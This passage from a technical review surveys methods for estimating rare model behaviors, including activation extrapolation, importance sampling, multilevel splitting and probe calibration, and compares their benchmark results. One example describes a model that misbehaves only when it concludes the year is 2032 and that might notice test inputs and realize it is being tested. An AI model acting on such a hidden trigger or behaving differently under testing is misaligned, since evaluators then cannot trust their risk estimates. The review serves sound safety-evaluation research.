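Several of the methods often return an estimate of 0, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore corrected every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it, fitting a, b and c to the known true probabilities of the other tokens. When a method returns 0 for every token, as ordinary sampling nearly always does here, the correction turns all its estimates into the same constant, which is a reasonable baseline. For example, if the true probabilities were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale between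 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be about 1 in a million, with an average loss of 2.4.

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and GLD barely beat the constant baseline. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied widely between input distributions.

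The correction matters for forecasting. A method whose estimates are always ten times too high is not penalized, because the fitted a removes the error. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method distinguishes more likely tokens from less likely ones, after a correction that no forecaster would have for a new model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that QLD without the correction tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to its independence assumption and try to fix it by sampling from a fitted distribution of activations.

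The comparison is evidence against activation extrapolation, at least as it stood in 2024. In an online discussion, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper published this year at ICLR?*, a researcher who calls ARC's agenda "our agenda" describes the paper as a negative result for that agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The researcher adds that these first experiments were not conclusive.

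### Estimating without an example

ARC kept working on extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one query that produces the event, and for a cryptographic hash that search is hopeless. Recombination can handle a small version of this problem. A 32-bit hash takes a particular value with probability 2⁻³². Among 65,536 random inputs, on average one will match the first 16 bits of that value and one will match the last 16, but the chance that any input matches all 32 is about 1 in 65,536. Treating the two halves as independent and multiplying their frequencies gives 1/65,536², which is exactly 2⁻³², without needing an input that produces the value.

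ARC's example is SHA-256, which has 256 output bits. Splitting the output into two parts would fail, because no feasibly sized sample contains an input that matches even 128 bits. An estimator would have to detect that the output consists of many independent pieces. The hash argument therefore supports looking for better extrapolation methods more than it supports QLD.

Hilton gives an example closer to the behavior that worries safety researchers, in which a model behaves well unless it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could feed it news articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realize that it is being tested. The tester could instead randomize the details that are hard to get right, such as the president's name. An estimator might then identify three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model behaves badly when all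 three are active. If each neuron is active for 1 in 1,000 articles, independently of the others, the probability of bad behavior is 1 in a billion. The tester can learn this without finding an article that triggers it.

QLD could not do this because it uses only last-layer activations. If the three neurons affect the final activation only when all of them are active, the final activations from 65,536 ordinary articles will probably contain no sign of that effect, in which case any distribution fitted to them will miss it too. When a listener asked in what sense QLD looked inside the model at all, Hilton replied that the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

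ARC also wants to train models against the estimate. A developer who uses importance sampling for this has to find failures and train on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Gradient descent could in principle lower an extrapolated estimate even if nobody had found a failure.

### Following a distribution through random networks

ARC then set language models aside for a while to study a simpler kind of network whose intermediate layers can be analyzed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates average outputs without running the network on any inputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, alternates between multiplying its activations by a matrix and applying a simple function to each entry. The paper mainly uses ReLU, which replaces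 negative numbers with 0. The weights are random, the inputs are normally distributed, and the goal is to find the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. A matrix W changes the mean μ to Wμ and the covariance Σ to WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow similar exact rules. The ReLU step needs an approximation based on a series expansion. A normally distributed entry with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 after the ReLU. The next matrix adds up many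 such entries when the network is wide, which brings the result back toward a normal distribution, so a few low-order cumulants can be enough.

For networks of fixed depth whose functions are polynomials, the team proved that a version of the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments, the team compared the method with sampling on ReLU networks of width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both. The method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage in running time was smaller, which the team attributes largely to unoptimized code.

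The rare-event test is the most relevant to forecasting. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million, and was more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

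One of the alternatives closely resembles GLD. It samples the network, fits a normal distribution to the input of the last function, and calculates the probability above 3 under that distribution. Using cumulant propagation instead of sampling to calculate the mean and variance hardly changed its accuracy, so most of the error came from assuming a normal distribution. Adding a third cumulant improved accuracy, especially when it was calculated by propagation rather than from samples.

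The size of this effect follows from a standard correction. For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant γ, the probability of exceeding x is approximately

1 − Φ(x) + (γ/6)(x² − 1)φ(x)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If γ is 0.1, a slight asymmetry, the probability of exceeding 3 rises by about 44%, and the probability of exceeding 5 triples. A normal fit can therefore describe the bulk of the activations very well and still be far off in the tail.

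None of this transfers directly to a deployed language model. The guarantees are for random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the method would miss. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it did slightly worse than with ordinary training. They suggest that handling trained networks may require access to the training history. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the queries that users send.

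### Real queries and whole replies

QLD and GLD need only a sample of queries, and ARC points out that both could be applied unchanged to inputs whose tokens depend on one another, whereas ITGIS relies on independent positions. A forecaster could run QLD on logged conversations, but Wu and Hilton's benchmark doesn't show how accurate it would be there. Real queries fall into groups, which are a likely source of dependence between the components a and b. Suppose 1% of queries contain code, another 1% contain poetry, and none contain both. Suppose also that the target token has the highest logit only when an a found only with code occurs with a b found only with poetry. This never happens, but QLD pairs a and b from different queries and would estimate its probability at about 1 in 10,000. Whitening removes correlation but can leave other dependence, so it would not reliably prevent this error.

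QLD can be extended from one token to a fixed sentence, though Wu and Hilton did not try this. At temperature 0, the model writes a particular 20-token sentence exactly when each of its tokens has the highest logit, given the query and the earlier tokens of the sentence. A single pass over the query and the sentence yields all 20 activations, which together form a vector of 10,240 numbers in the models that Wu and Hilton used. Linear inequalities still define the winning region, so every step of QLD carries over. However, the evaluator would need well over 10,240 samples to whiten such a vector, and the estimate would leave out every other wording of the same answer, as the fixed-sentence measure of Jones and colleagues does. Random sampling of replies is less of an obstacle in principle because, as Hilton notes, the random numbers used in sampling can count as part of the input.

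Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model as a judge, which could reduce a behavior with many possible wordings to a one-token event. The judge reads the reply and ends with "yes" or "no", so "yes" corresponds to a known region of the judge's final activation space, and QLD could recombine the judge's activations. But the evaluator would have to generate and judge a full reply for every sample. The recombined activations would also reflect how close the judge came to saying "yes", which may have little to do with how close the model came to misbehaving.

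Replacing the token with a probe threshold would make QLD useless in its usual form. The region where a linear probe's margin exceeds a threshold has a single flat boundary, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular to that boundary. Whether an activation crosses it then depends only on a, not b, so the n² combinations reproduce the fraction already seen in the n samples. A forecaster would have to either fit a tail to the margins, or choose a different direction and justify the independence assumption for it.

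A method from October 2026 extrapolates rates for whole replies by changing the model instead of modeling its activations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) starts from an amplified version of the model in which failures are common enough to count. If P(α) is the failure rate at amplification α, and α = 0 is the model itself, ALE measures log P at one amplified level α* along with its slope s, and follows a straight line back:

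log P(0) ≈ log P(α*) − α*s

Estimating the slope doesn't require a second batch of labeled replies, because the token probabilities recorded during generation show how each reply responds to amplification. Suppose 10% of replies fail at α* = 2 and the failure rate rises by a factor of 100 per unit of α. The estimate for the original model is then 1 in 100,000. If log₁₀ P curves with α, the error in log₁₀ P grows with the square of the distance extrapolated. For example, a second derivative of −0.5 would make the true rate 1 in a million. Unlike QLD, ALE can handle any failure that a grader can recognize in a finished reply. However, such failures have to occur in the amplified model's replies, so ALE doesn't help with a trigger like Hilton's 2032 if amplification doesn't make the model act on it more often.

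## Sampling rare activations step by step

QLD recombines pieces of the activations from its 65,536 queries, so none of the pieces is more extreme than those the queries produced. Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which Parulekar and Liu published in July 2026, can go beyond the sample. It moves activations toward the target token through a series of levels and estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before. It assumes a distribution of activations, and this assumption seems to cause its largest errors.

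### A rare event as a product of common ones

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates the probability that a score s reaches a target value τ. It sets intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < τ and uses the identity

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) ⋯ P(s ≥ τ, given s ≥ last level)

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to 1 in a million, and a fairly small sample is enough to estimate each one. For a score with a standard normal distribution, the levels would be as follows.

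| Level | Share of the previous group that reaches it | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2.33 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3.09 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4.26 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.75 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The algorithm might start with 2,000 random samples and set the first level at the 90th percentile of their scores. It discards the 1,800 samples below that level and copies the other 200 until it has 2,000 again. Because many of the copies are identical, it then moves each one at random many times, rejecting any move that would take its score below the level. With suitable rules for the moves, the group becomes a new sample from the part of the distribution above the level. The algorithm sets the next level from the new scores and repeats these steps until the level reaches τ.

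If the 2,000 samples at each level were independent, the estimate of each factor of 0.1 would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 2,000) = 0.0045. Six factors would give a total of about 0.027, or a relative error of 16%. Direct sampling would need about 37 million draws to match this. Splitting uses 12,000 samples, but it also requires computing all the moves.

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) dates splitting to the 1950s and the versions that choose their levels during the run to the 2000s. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to image classifiers by perturbing their inputs. Text is harder to change gradually than pixel values, because replacing one token can change a model's output completely. Eshra and colleagues use splitting without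 access to a model's internals, while Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem of discrete text by changing activations instead.

### How GA-AMLS moves an activation

GA-AMLS starts from the last-layer activations of 65,536 queries, taken just before LayerNorm, which rescales each activation before the output matrix converts it to logits. It whitens these activations, as QLD does. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target token ranks first when the score reaches 0. Computing a score requires only LayerNorm and the output matrix, not another pass through the whole model.

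The moves require a rule for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu assume that each of the 512 whitened entries independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom, ν, increase, and the distribution approaches the normal as ν goes to infinity. The tail index ξ is 1/ν, so their choice of ν = 5 gives ξ = 0.2.

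From a whitened activation u, the sampler proposes

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·noise

where π is the assumed density and h is the step size. The gradient is that of the assumed density, not of the target token's score. It pulls activations back toward typical values, and only the rising levels push them toward the token. For one entry with value u, the gradient is −(ν + 1)u/(ν + u²). At u = 6, this pull is 0.88 when ν = 5, compared with 6 for a normal distribution, so the Student-t assumption makes it much easier for activations to stay at extreme values.

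The sampler rejects every proposal below the current level. It accepts the rest with a probability that keeps the group distributed according to π above that level. In the experiments, GA-AMLS moved 2,000 activations 900 times at each level and set the next level at the 60th percentile. About 40% of the activations are above each new level, so each level multiplies the estimate by about 0.4. If 60% of the activations produce the target after 14 levels, the estimate is 0.4¹⁴ × 0.6, or about 1.6 in a million. Reaching 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels.

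### The assumed tail drives the answer

Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on 100 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which are high enough to check by direct sampling. Versions that assumed a normal distribution had a median of 5.12 times the loss of matching Student-t versions. Replacing the gradient-guided moves with a plain random walk multiplied the loss by a median of 2.10, even though the random walk made twice as many moves. The method then relied on the tail they chose for tokens as rare as 1 in a billion, where checking it by direct sampling would have taken more than a reasonable amount of compute.

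A simplified example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the target wins when an activation moves more than 6 units along a direction that weights all 512 whitened entries equally. The table gives the probability that the target wins under three assumptions.

| Assumed distribution of whitened activations | Probability of passing 6 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in a billion |
| Independent Student-t entries, ν = 5 | about 1 in 500,000 |
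| Student-t with a shared tail, ν = 5 | about 1 in 1,100 |

With independent entries, an extreme value in one entry hardly changes the total, so the distribution along this direction is nearly normal again. Most of the difference from the first row comes from the larger variance, which is 5/3 for a Student-t distribution with ν = 5 and a scale of 1, compared with 1 for whitened activations. With a shared tail, all the entries tend to become large together, so the total keeps its heavy tail.

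The published algorithm fixes the scale at 1, so lowering ν makes the distribution wider as well as heavier-tailed. This complicates Parulekar and Liu's test of the assumption. They varied ν for 12 target tokens on inputs of random hexadecimal characters and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The variances in the table apply only if they kept the scale at 1.

| Degrees of freedom | Variance | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
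|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 1 | 11 of 12 |

The results depend on the assumed distribution, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the tail from the effect of the spread. Two other input distributions showed much smaller effects. Heavier tails are therefore not a general remedy, and the best ν for one set of queries may be wrong for another. A shared tail with ν = 5 removed the one remaining severe underestimate on hexadecimal inputs, but this is only suggestive because it involves a single token.

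### Activations that no query produces

With perfect sampling, GA-AMLS's estimates would average out to the correct probability under its assumed distribution. That probability can differ from the one for real queries, and using more compute doesn't reduce the difference.

Parulekar and Liu checked this by running the method five times on each of 264 targets. Within each combination of model and input distribution, the typical spread between runs was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, while the errors of different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. An evaluator who judged the method's accuracy by repeating it could therefore be confident in an estimate that was off by a factor of 1,000. The moves also seemed to work properly. Each level had 900 moves, and in the runs that the team examined, scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values within tens of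 moves. The assumed distribution is therefore the more likely cause of the worst errors.

One weakness of GA-AMLS is that it assumes all 512 entries are independent. This is a stronger assumption than QLD's, which is that two parts are independent, but an evaluator can use a different distribution instead.

The assumed distribution also gives some probability to every possible activation. Strings of hexadecimal characters may never produce an activation typical of a Spanish sentence, but a smooth distribution fitted to their activations still gives it some probability. If such activations produce the target token, they raise the estimate even though no query in the input distribution can cause the event. Starting from real activations doesn't prevent this, because the sampler then moves them hundreds of times. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods,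 including QLD, and recommend checking the results against actual inputs.

### Why the cost of an error changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, using the same three models and eight input distributions. They fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. They also dropped the correction that Wu and Hilton had fitted to known probabilities, so they compared the methods' uncorrected estimates.

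The two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, often found no query that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned estimates of 0. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which errors are worse depends on what the estimate is for. Parulekar and Liu therefore score estimates with the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. With p as the true probability and q as the estimate, the loss is

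p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The parameter α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both equally, and above 1.5 it penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0. Setting γ above 0 gives extra weight to rarer events. With ε = 0, γ = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. The table shows the loss for different errors when ε is negligible and γ = 0.

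| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59.3 | 992 |

Suppose one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, while another's are exact for nine tokens out of ten and 1,000 times too low for the tenth. The second method has a lower average loss at α = 1.5 (5.9 against 16.2), but the first has a much lower one at α = 2 (3.6 against 99). The same reversal happens in the benchmark results.

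| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS wins clearly on two models when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. On the 2-layer model, it nearly ties with QLD because of hexadecimal inputs, where its loss was 273. Its average loss on the other seven distributions was 19, compared with 52 for QLD. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD wins on all three models because its errors are mostly overestimates. This doesn't mean its estimates of the true probabilities are more accurate, but in a safety review, an estimate that is far too high may do less harm than one that is far too low.

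Both methods are still very inaccurate. On the 1-layer model, GA-AMLS's average loss at α = 1.5 is the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110. For QLD, the factor is about 1,300. A few very bad estimates can dominate these averages, so the typical error may be smaller. But all the target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so a constant guess of 1 in 10 million would have a loss of at most 16.2 on any of them, which is less than either method's average loss on any of the three models. A forecaster would not know the range needed to choose that constant, but the comparison shows that the uncorrected estimates are far from usable.

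GA-AMLS also takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token and three to seven times as long as the importance-sampling methods, so the comparison did not give each method the same computing resources. The comparison also leaves out a newer version of MHIS that uses a "delayed acceptance" step, which Cao, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) propose in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*.

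### Where the advantage remains

Because the benchmark's reference probabilities are least reliable for the rarest tokens, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the reference samples. At α = 1.5 without extra weight for rare events, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, and its performance relative to QLD worsened, especially on the 2-layer model.

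Grouping the tokens by rarity shows why. The table gives the loss at α = 1.5, with QLD first in each pair.

| Occurrences in 4.3 billion samples | Approximate probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 1 to 5 in a billion | 139 / 18 | 108 / 18 | 95 / 19 |
| 50 to 200 | 12 to 47 in a billion | 73 / 16 | 51 / 21 | 45 / 12 |
| 200 to 2,000 | 47 to 470 in a billion | 34 / 21 | 36 / 28 | 33 / 20 |
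| 2,000 or more | above 470 in a billion | 14 / 13 | 15 / 89 | 10 / 31 |

The second row is the best evidence for GA-AMLS, since its tokens are rare but their reference probabilities have a relative error of at most about 14%. In that row, GA-AMLS has less than half of QLD's loss on every model. Its loss changes little as tokens become rarer, while QLD's rises steeply. For the most common tokens, QLD has the lower loss on two of the three models.

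The constant ε could favor GA-AMLS in the top row, because it makes the penalty for severe underestimates smaller for the rarest tokens. At the value used for these results, an estimate of 0 receives a penalty of about 30 when the true probability is 1 in a billion, but more than 3,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. However, GA-AMLS kept its lead on the 1- and 4-layer models when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. It also did better on all three models by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't use ε.

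### Larger models and longer outputs

All these results are for single tokens at temperature 0, in transformers with one to four layers and on inputs whose tokens are independent. Literature searches have found no extension of GA-AMLS to larger models or to behaviors that take more than one token.

Splitting would add little if the score were a linear probe's margin instead of a difference between logits. Once an evaluator assumes a distribution for the activations, that assumption determines the distribution of any weighted sum of their entries, so the sampler would only recover the tail of that distribution. Fitting a tail directly to the observed margins requires fewer assumptions.

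The closest later work on larger models applies splitting to partly written replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies to one fixed prompt and give each an equal share of the probability. At set points, they group the replies by their activations, then copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones. Each group's total probability stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. Later in the reply, they switch to grouping by a classifier's score. Every activation comes from text the model wrote, so they don't need to assume a distribution.

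Their gains so far are modest. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 under a 33-million-parameter model, direct sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples to match the best grouping. Grouping by the classifier's score alone did worse than direct sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 samples gave average estimates within 14% to 26% of the reference values for three kinds of harmful reply, but even the rarest had a probability of 1 in 400. These results support using activations to guide sampling in a modern model, but they don't cover the probabilities near 1 in a billion that Parulekar and Liu designed GA-AMLS to estimate.

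Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rarer events in somewhat larger models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's weights until the event becomes common, then reweights the replies to recover its original probability. The team tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For tokens with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million of appearing anywhere in a GPT-2 output of up to 50 tokens, 128 samples after training gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 15. The team also estimated the probability that three chosen words appear in a set order in a 10-token output, down to about 1 in 800,000. These are multi-token events, but the method needs a training signal that makes the event more likely. Such a signal is easy to write for chosen words but much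 harder for a behavior such as deception.

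## Converting probe scores into behavior rates

A forecaster who has fitted the tail of the probe margins must still convert them into a behavior rate, because a margin is not a probability.

This takes two functions. The density f(s) describes how common each score s is, and the calibration curve g(s) gives the probability of the behavior at that score. Together they give the behavior rate:

rate = ∫ g(s) f(s) ds

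The formula holds even for a score unrelated to the behavior, in which case g is flat and equals the overall behavior rate. A tail fit estimates f at high scores but provides no information about g, and labels are scarcest at those scores. Of 10,000 labeled queries, about one will score above the 99.99th percentile, and a single label can hardly distinguish a g of 1% from a g of 50%.

### Correcting for the base rate

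A probe's sigmoid output depends on the mix of examples in its training set, so it can't be read directly as a value of g. Suppose researchers train a probe on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and it outputs 0.99 for a query. In a population where half the queries lead to the behavior, the odds that this one does are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 100,000 queries lead to the behavior, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by about 0.00001, which gives odds of 0.00099, or a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

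On the margin scale, the same correction is a subtraction. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, write τ for the fraction of positives in the population and ȳ for the fraction in the training sample. The corrected constant is

b − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

For τ = 0.00001 and ȳ = 0.5, this lowers every margin by 11.5.

| Sigmoid output | Margin before correction | Corrected probability |
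|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 1 in 2 |

At half precision, the outputs in the last two rows would both round to 1, although one probability is more than five times the other.

The correction can't produce a forecast by itself because τ is the behavior rate, which the forecaster is trying to find. King and Zeng's main example is a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. τ is easy to calculate there because historians can list all the wars, but nobody has such a list for a model's future failures. If harmless queries outnumber dangerous ones at every score, averaging the corrected probabilities over all traffic returns the rate the forecaster assumed.

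The correction also requires the positive and negative examples to be random samples of their classes. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the general population, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care. Similarly, a probe trained on positives from a jailbreak collection and negatives from ordinary chats may partly detect which collection a query came from, and changing the constant won't fix that.

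Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of an event when there are few positives. In a simplified case that King and Zeng work out, the constant is too low by about 1 divided by twice the number of positives, which makes the estimated probabilities about 5% too low with 10 positives and 22% too low with 2. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, stresses that the number of events matters rather than their rarity. He considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem, but 2,000 among 100,000 plenty. For a forecaster, this bias is usually minor compared with the uncertainty about how steeply g rises.

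### How steeply the curve rises

Suppose the scores have an exponential distribution, so that P(S > s) = e^(−s), and that

g(s) = min(1, e^(k(s − s₀)))

where s₀ = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. One query in a million scores above s₀, and all of those queries lead to the behavior. Below s₀, the probability falls off at a speed set by k. Splitting the integral at s₀ gives

rate = ∫₀^s₀ e^(k(s − s₀)) e^(−s) ds + e^(−s₀) = (k·e^(−s₀) − e^(−k·s₀))/(k − 1)

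for any k other than 1. The distribution of scores is the same in every row of the table.

| k | Behavior rate | Share from the lowest-scoring 99% of queries | Share from the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 15 in a million | 31% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 in a million | 0.005% | 95% |

Even with a perfect forecast of the score's tail, the behavior rate could therefore differ by a factor of 1,000. The result depends on whether g rises faster than f falls. Rare high scores account for most of the behavior when k is above 1, but ordinary queries do when k is below 1, because there are so many of them that their small individual risks add up to more. In that second case, extrapolating the tail to higher scores adds little to the estimate of the behavior rate, even if the extrapolation is accurate.

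A small test can rule out some slopes. With k = 0.5, a random test of 3,000 queries would produce about six failures, so a test with no failures would be very unlikely. With k = 0.75, the failure rate is about 1 in 8,000, and the same test would produce no failures 69% of the time. Although that rate is about 60 times higher than with k = 2, a test with no failures would barely help distinguish the two slopes.

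### When the highest scores are mostly error

The example assumes that risk keeps rising with the score, but it may level off or even fall. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a query's true risk V, on some suitable scale, and an error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes the same sum for reward models, where V is the true quality of a reply. Its theorems describe the average of V among cases where V + X exceeds a threshold t, assuming V and X are independent.

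If the error has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, this average approaches the overall average of V as t increases, so in the limit, choosing the highest scores is no better than choosing at random. This is roughly because a very high total requires an extreme value of either V or the error, and with a heavy-tailed error, it is nearly always the error. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

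The next table shows how this could look for a probe. V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has the same mean and variance in every column. Each entry is the average V of queries with exactly the given score. A double-exponential distribution has an exponential tail on each side.

| Score | Normal error | Double-exponential error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
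| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher average risk. With exponential tails, which neither theorem covers, the average risk stops rising at 1.4. With Student-t errors, queries that score 8 are on average less risky than queries that score 2. But at a score of 2, the probe with Student-t errors looks slightly better than the other two, so a test on ordinary queries would not reveal the problem.

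Applying these theorems to probes is an extrapolation, because the paper is about reward models and, according to the paper, independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, a disguised attack may combine a high true risk with a large negative error. The paper also describes a light-tailed total as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed, because two heavy-tailed parts would rarely cancel. A clearly positive tail index for a probe's margins is therefore a reason for suspicion, but this check is partial because only labels can show whether the heavy tail comes from risk or from error.

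### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The usual way to estimate g is to label some queries that were not part of the probe's training and fit a curve to them. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve,

g(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(αs + β)))

so the log-odds of the behavior are a straight line in the score. Isotonic regression assumes only that g never decreases. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared distance from the 0 and 1 labels. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) notes that this flexibility works well with plenty of data but overfits small samples, for which Platt's two parameters are more suitable.

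Platt scaling extrapolates its fitted line above the highest labeled score. Suppose the fitted slope α is 1 with a standard error of 0.2, and the forecaster needs g at a score 5 units above the highest labeled one. Even if the relationship is linear and the line's value at the highest labeled score is known exactly, the 95% interval for the odds extends a factor of 7 in each direction from the estimate. King and Zeng show that this kind of uncertainty also affects the best single estimate. For a small probability whose log-odds have a standard error of 1, averaging over the uncertainty raises the estimate by roughly half.

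The line itself may also be wrong. If half of the highest-scoring queries are crime fiction that the model handles safely, g will level off at 50% or less while the Platt curve approaches 100%. If the errors have a heavy tail, g may fall, which neither method can represent when its fitted curve is rising.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, and software typically extends the last step to scores above the highest labeled one. The height of that step can depend on a single label. If a labeled sample contains one positive, and it has the 50th-highest score, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 in 50 to every score from there upward and 0 to every score below. If the positive had the highest score instead, all higher scores would get a probability of 1. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) cites earlier work by Rüping showing that outliers also strongly affect Platt scaling.

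It also matters whether the forecaster applies Platt scaling to margins or to sigmoid outputs. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) studies models trained on all the positives but only a fraction of the negatives. It proves that if such a model is perfect on its own training distribution, Platt scaling applied to its output probabilities can't calibrate it for the full population. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, so a linear function of the outputs barely separates them, even though their odds differ by a factor of about 100. Applying Platt scaling to the logits, which for a probe are the margins, solves this problem.

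Phelps and colleagues recommend replacing the straight line with a smooth curve fitted to the logits. In their simulations, event rates ranged from about 1 in 450 to 1 in 9, and the calibration sets had at least 100,000 cases, so even the smallest set with the rarest events had about 220 positives. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of that size would have about one positive on average. A flexible curve also needs data at the scores where the forecaster uses it, so the forecaster still needs labels in the tail.

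### How well calibrated probes have been

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured the calibration of probes meant to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets of realistic text, including medical reports, red-teaming prompts and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o also labeled each text by rating its stakes from 1 to 10.

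The probes ranked texts well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92, but they mostly underestimated the stakes. Among texts with a given output, the share that GPT-4o had rated high-stakes was usually larger than the output. The error varied by dataset and was especially large for the mental health posts, where the ranking was also comparatively weak, and for a set of doctor–patient dialogues. The dialogue set had only 86 test examples, so its calibration curve is mostly noise. Because of the miscalibration, an output of 0.5 did not mark the point of greatest uncertainty, so the team chose texts with scores near the median to send to a larger model for reassessment.

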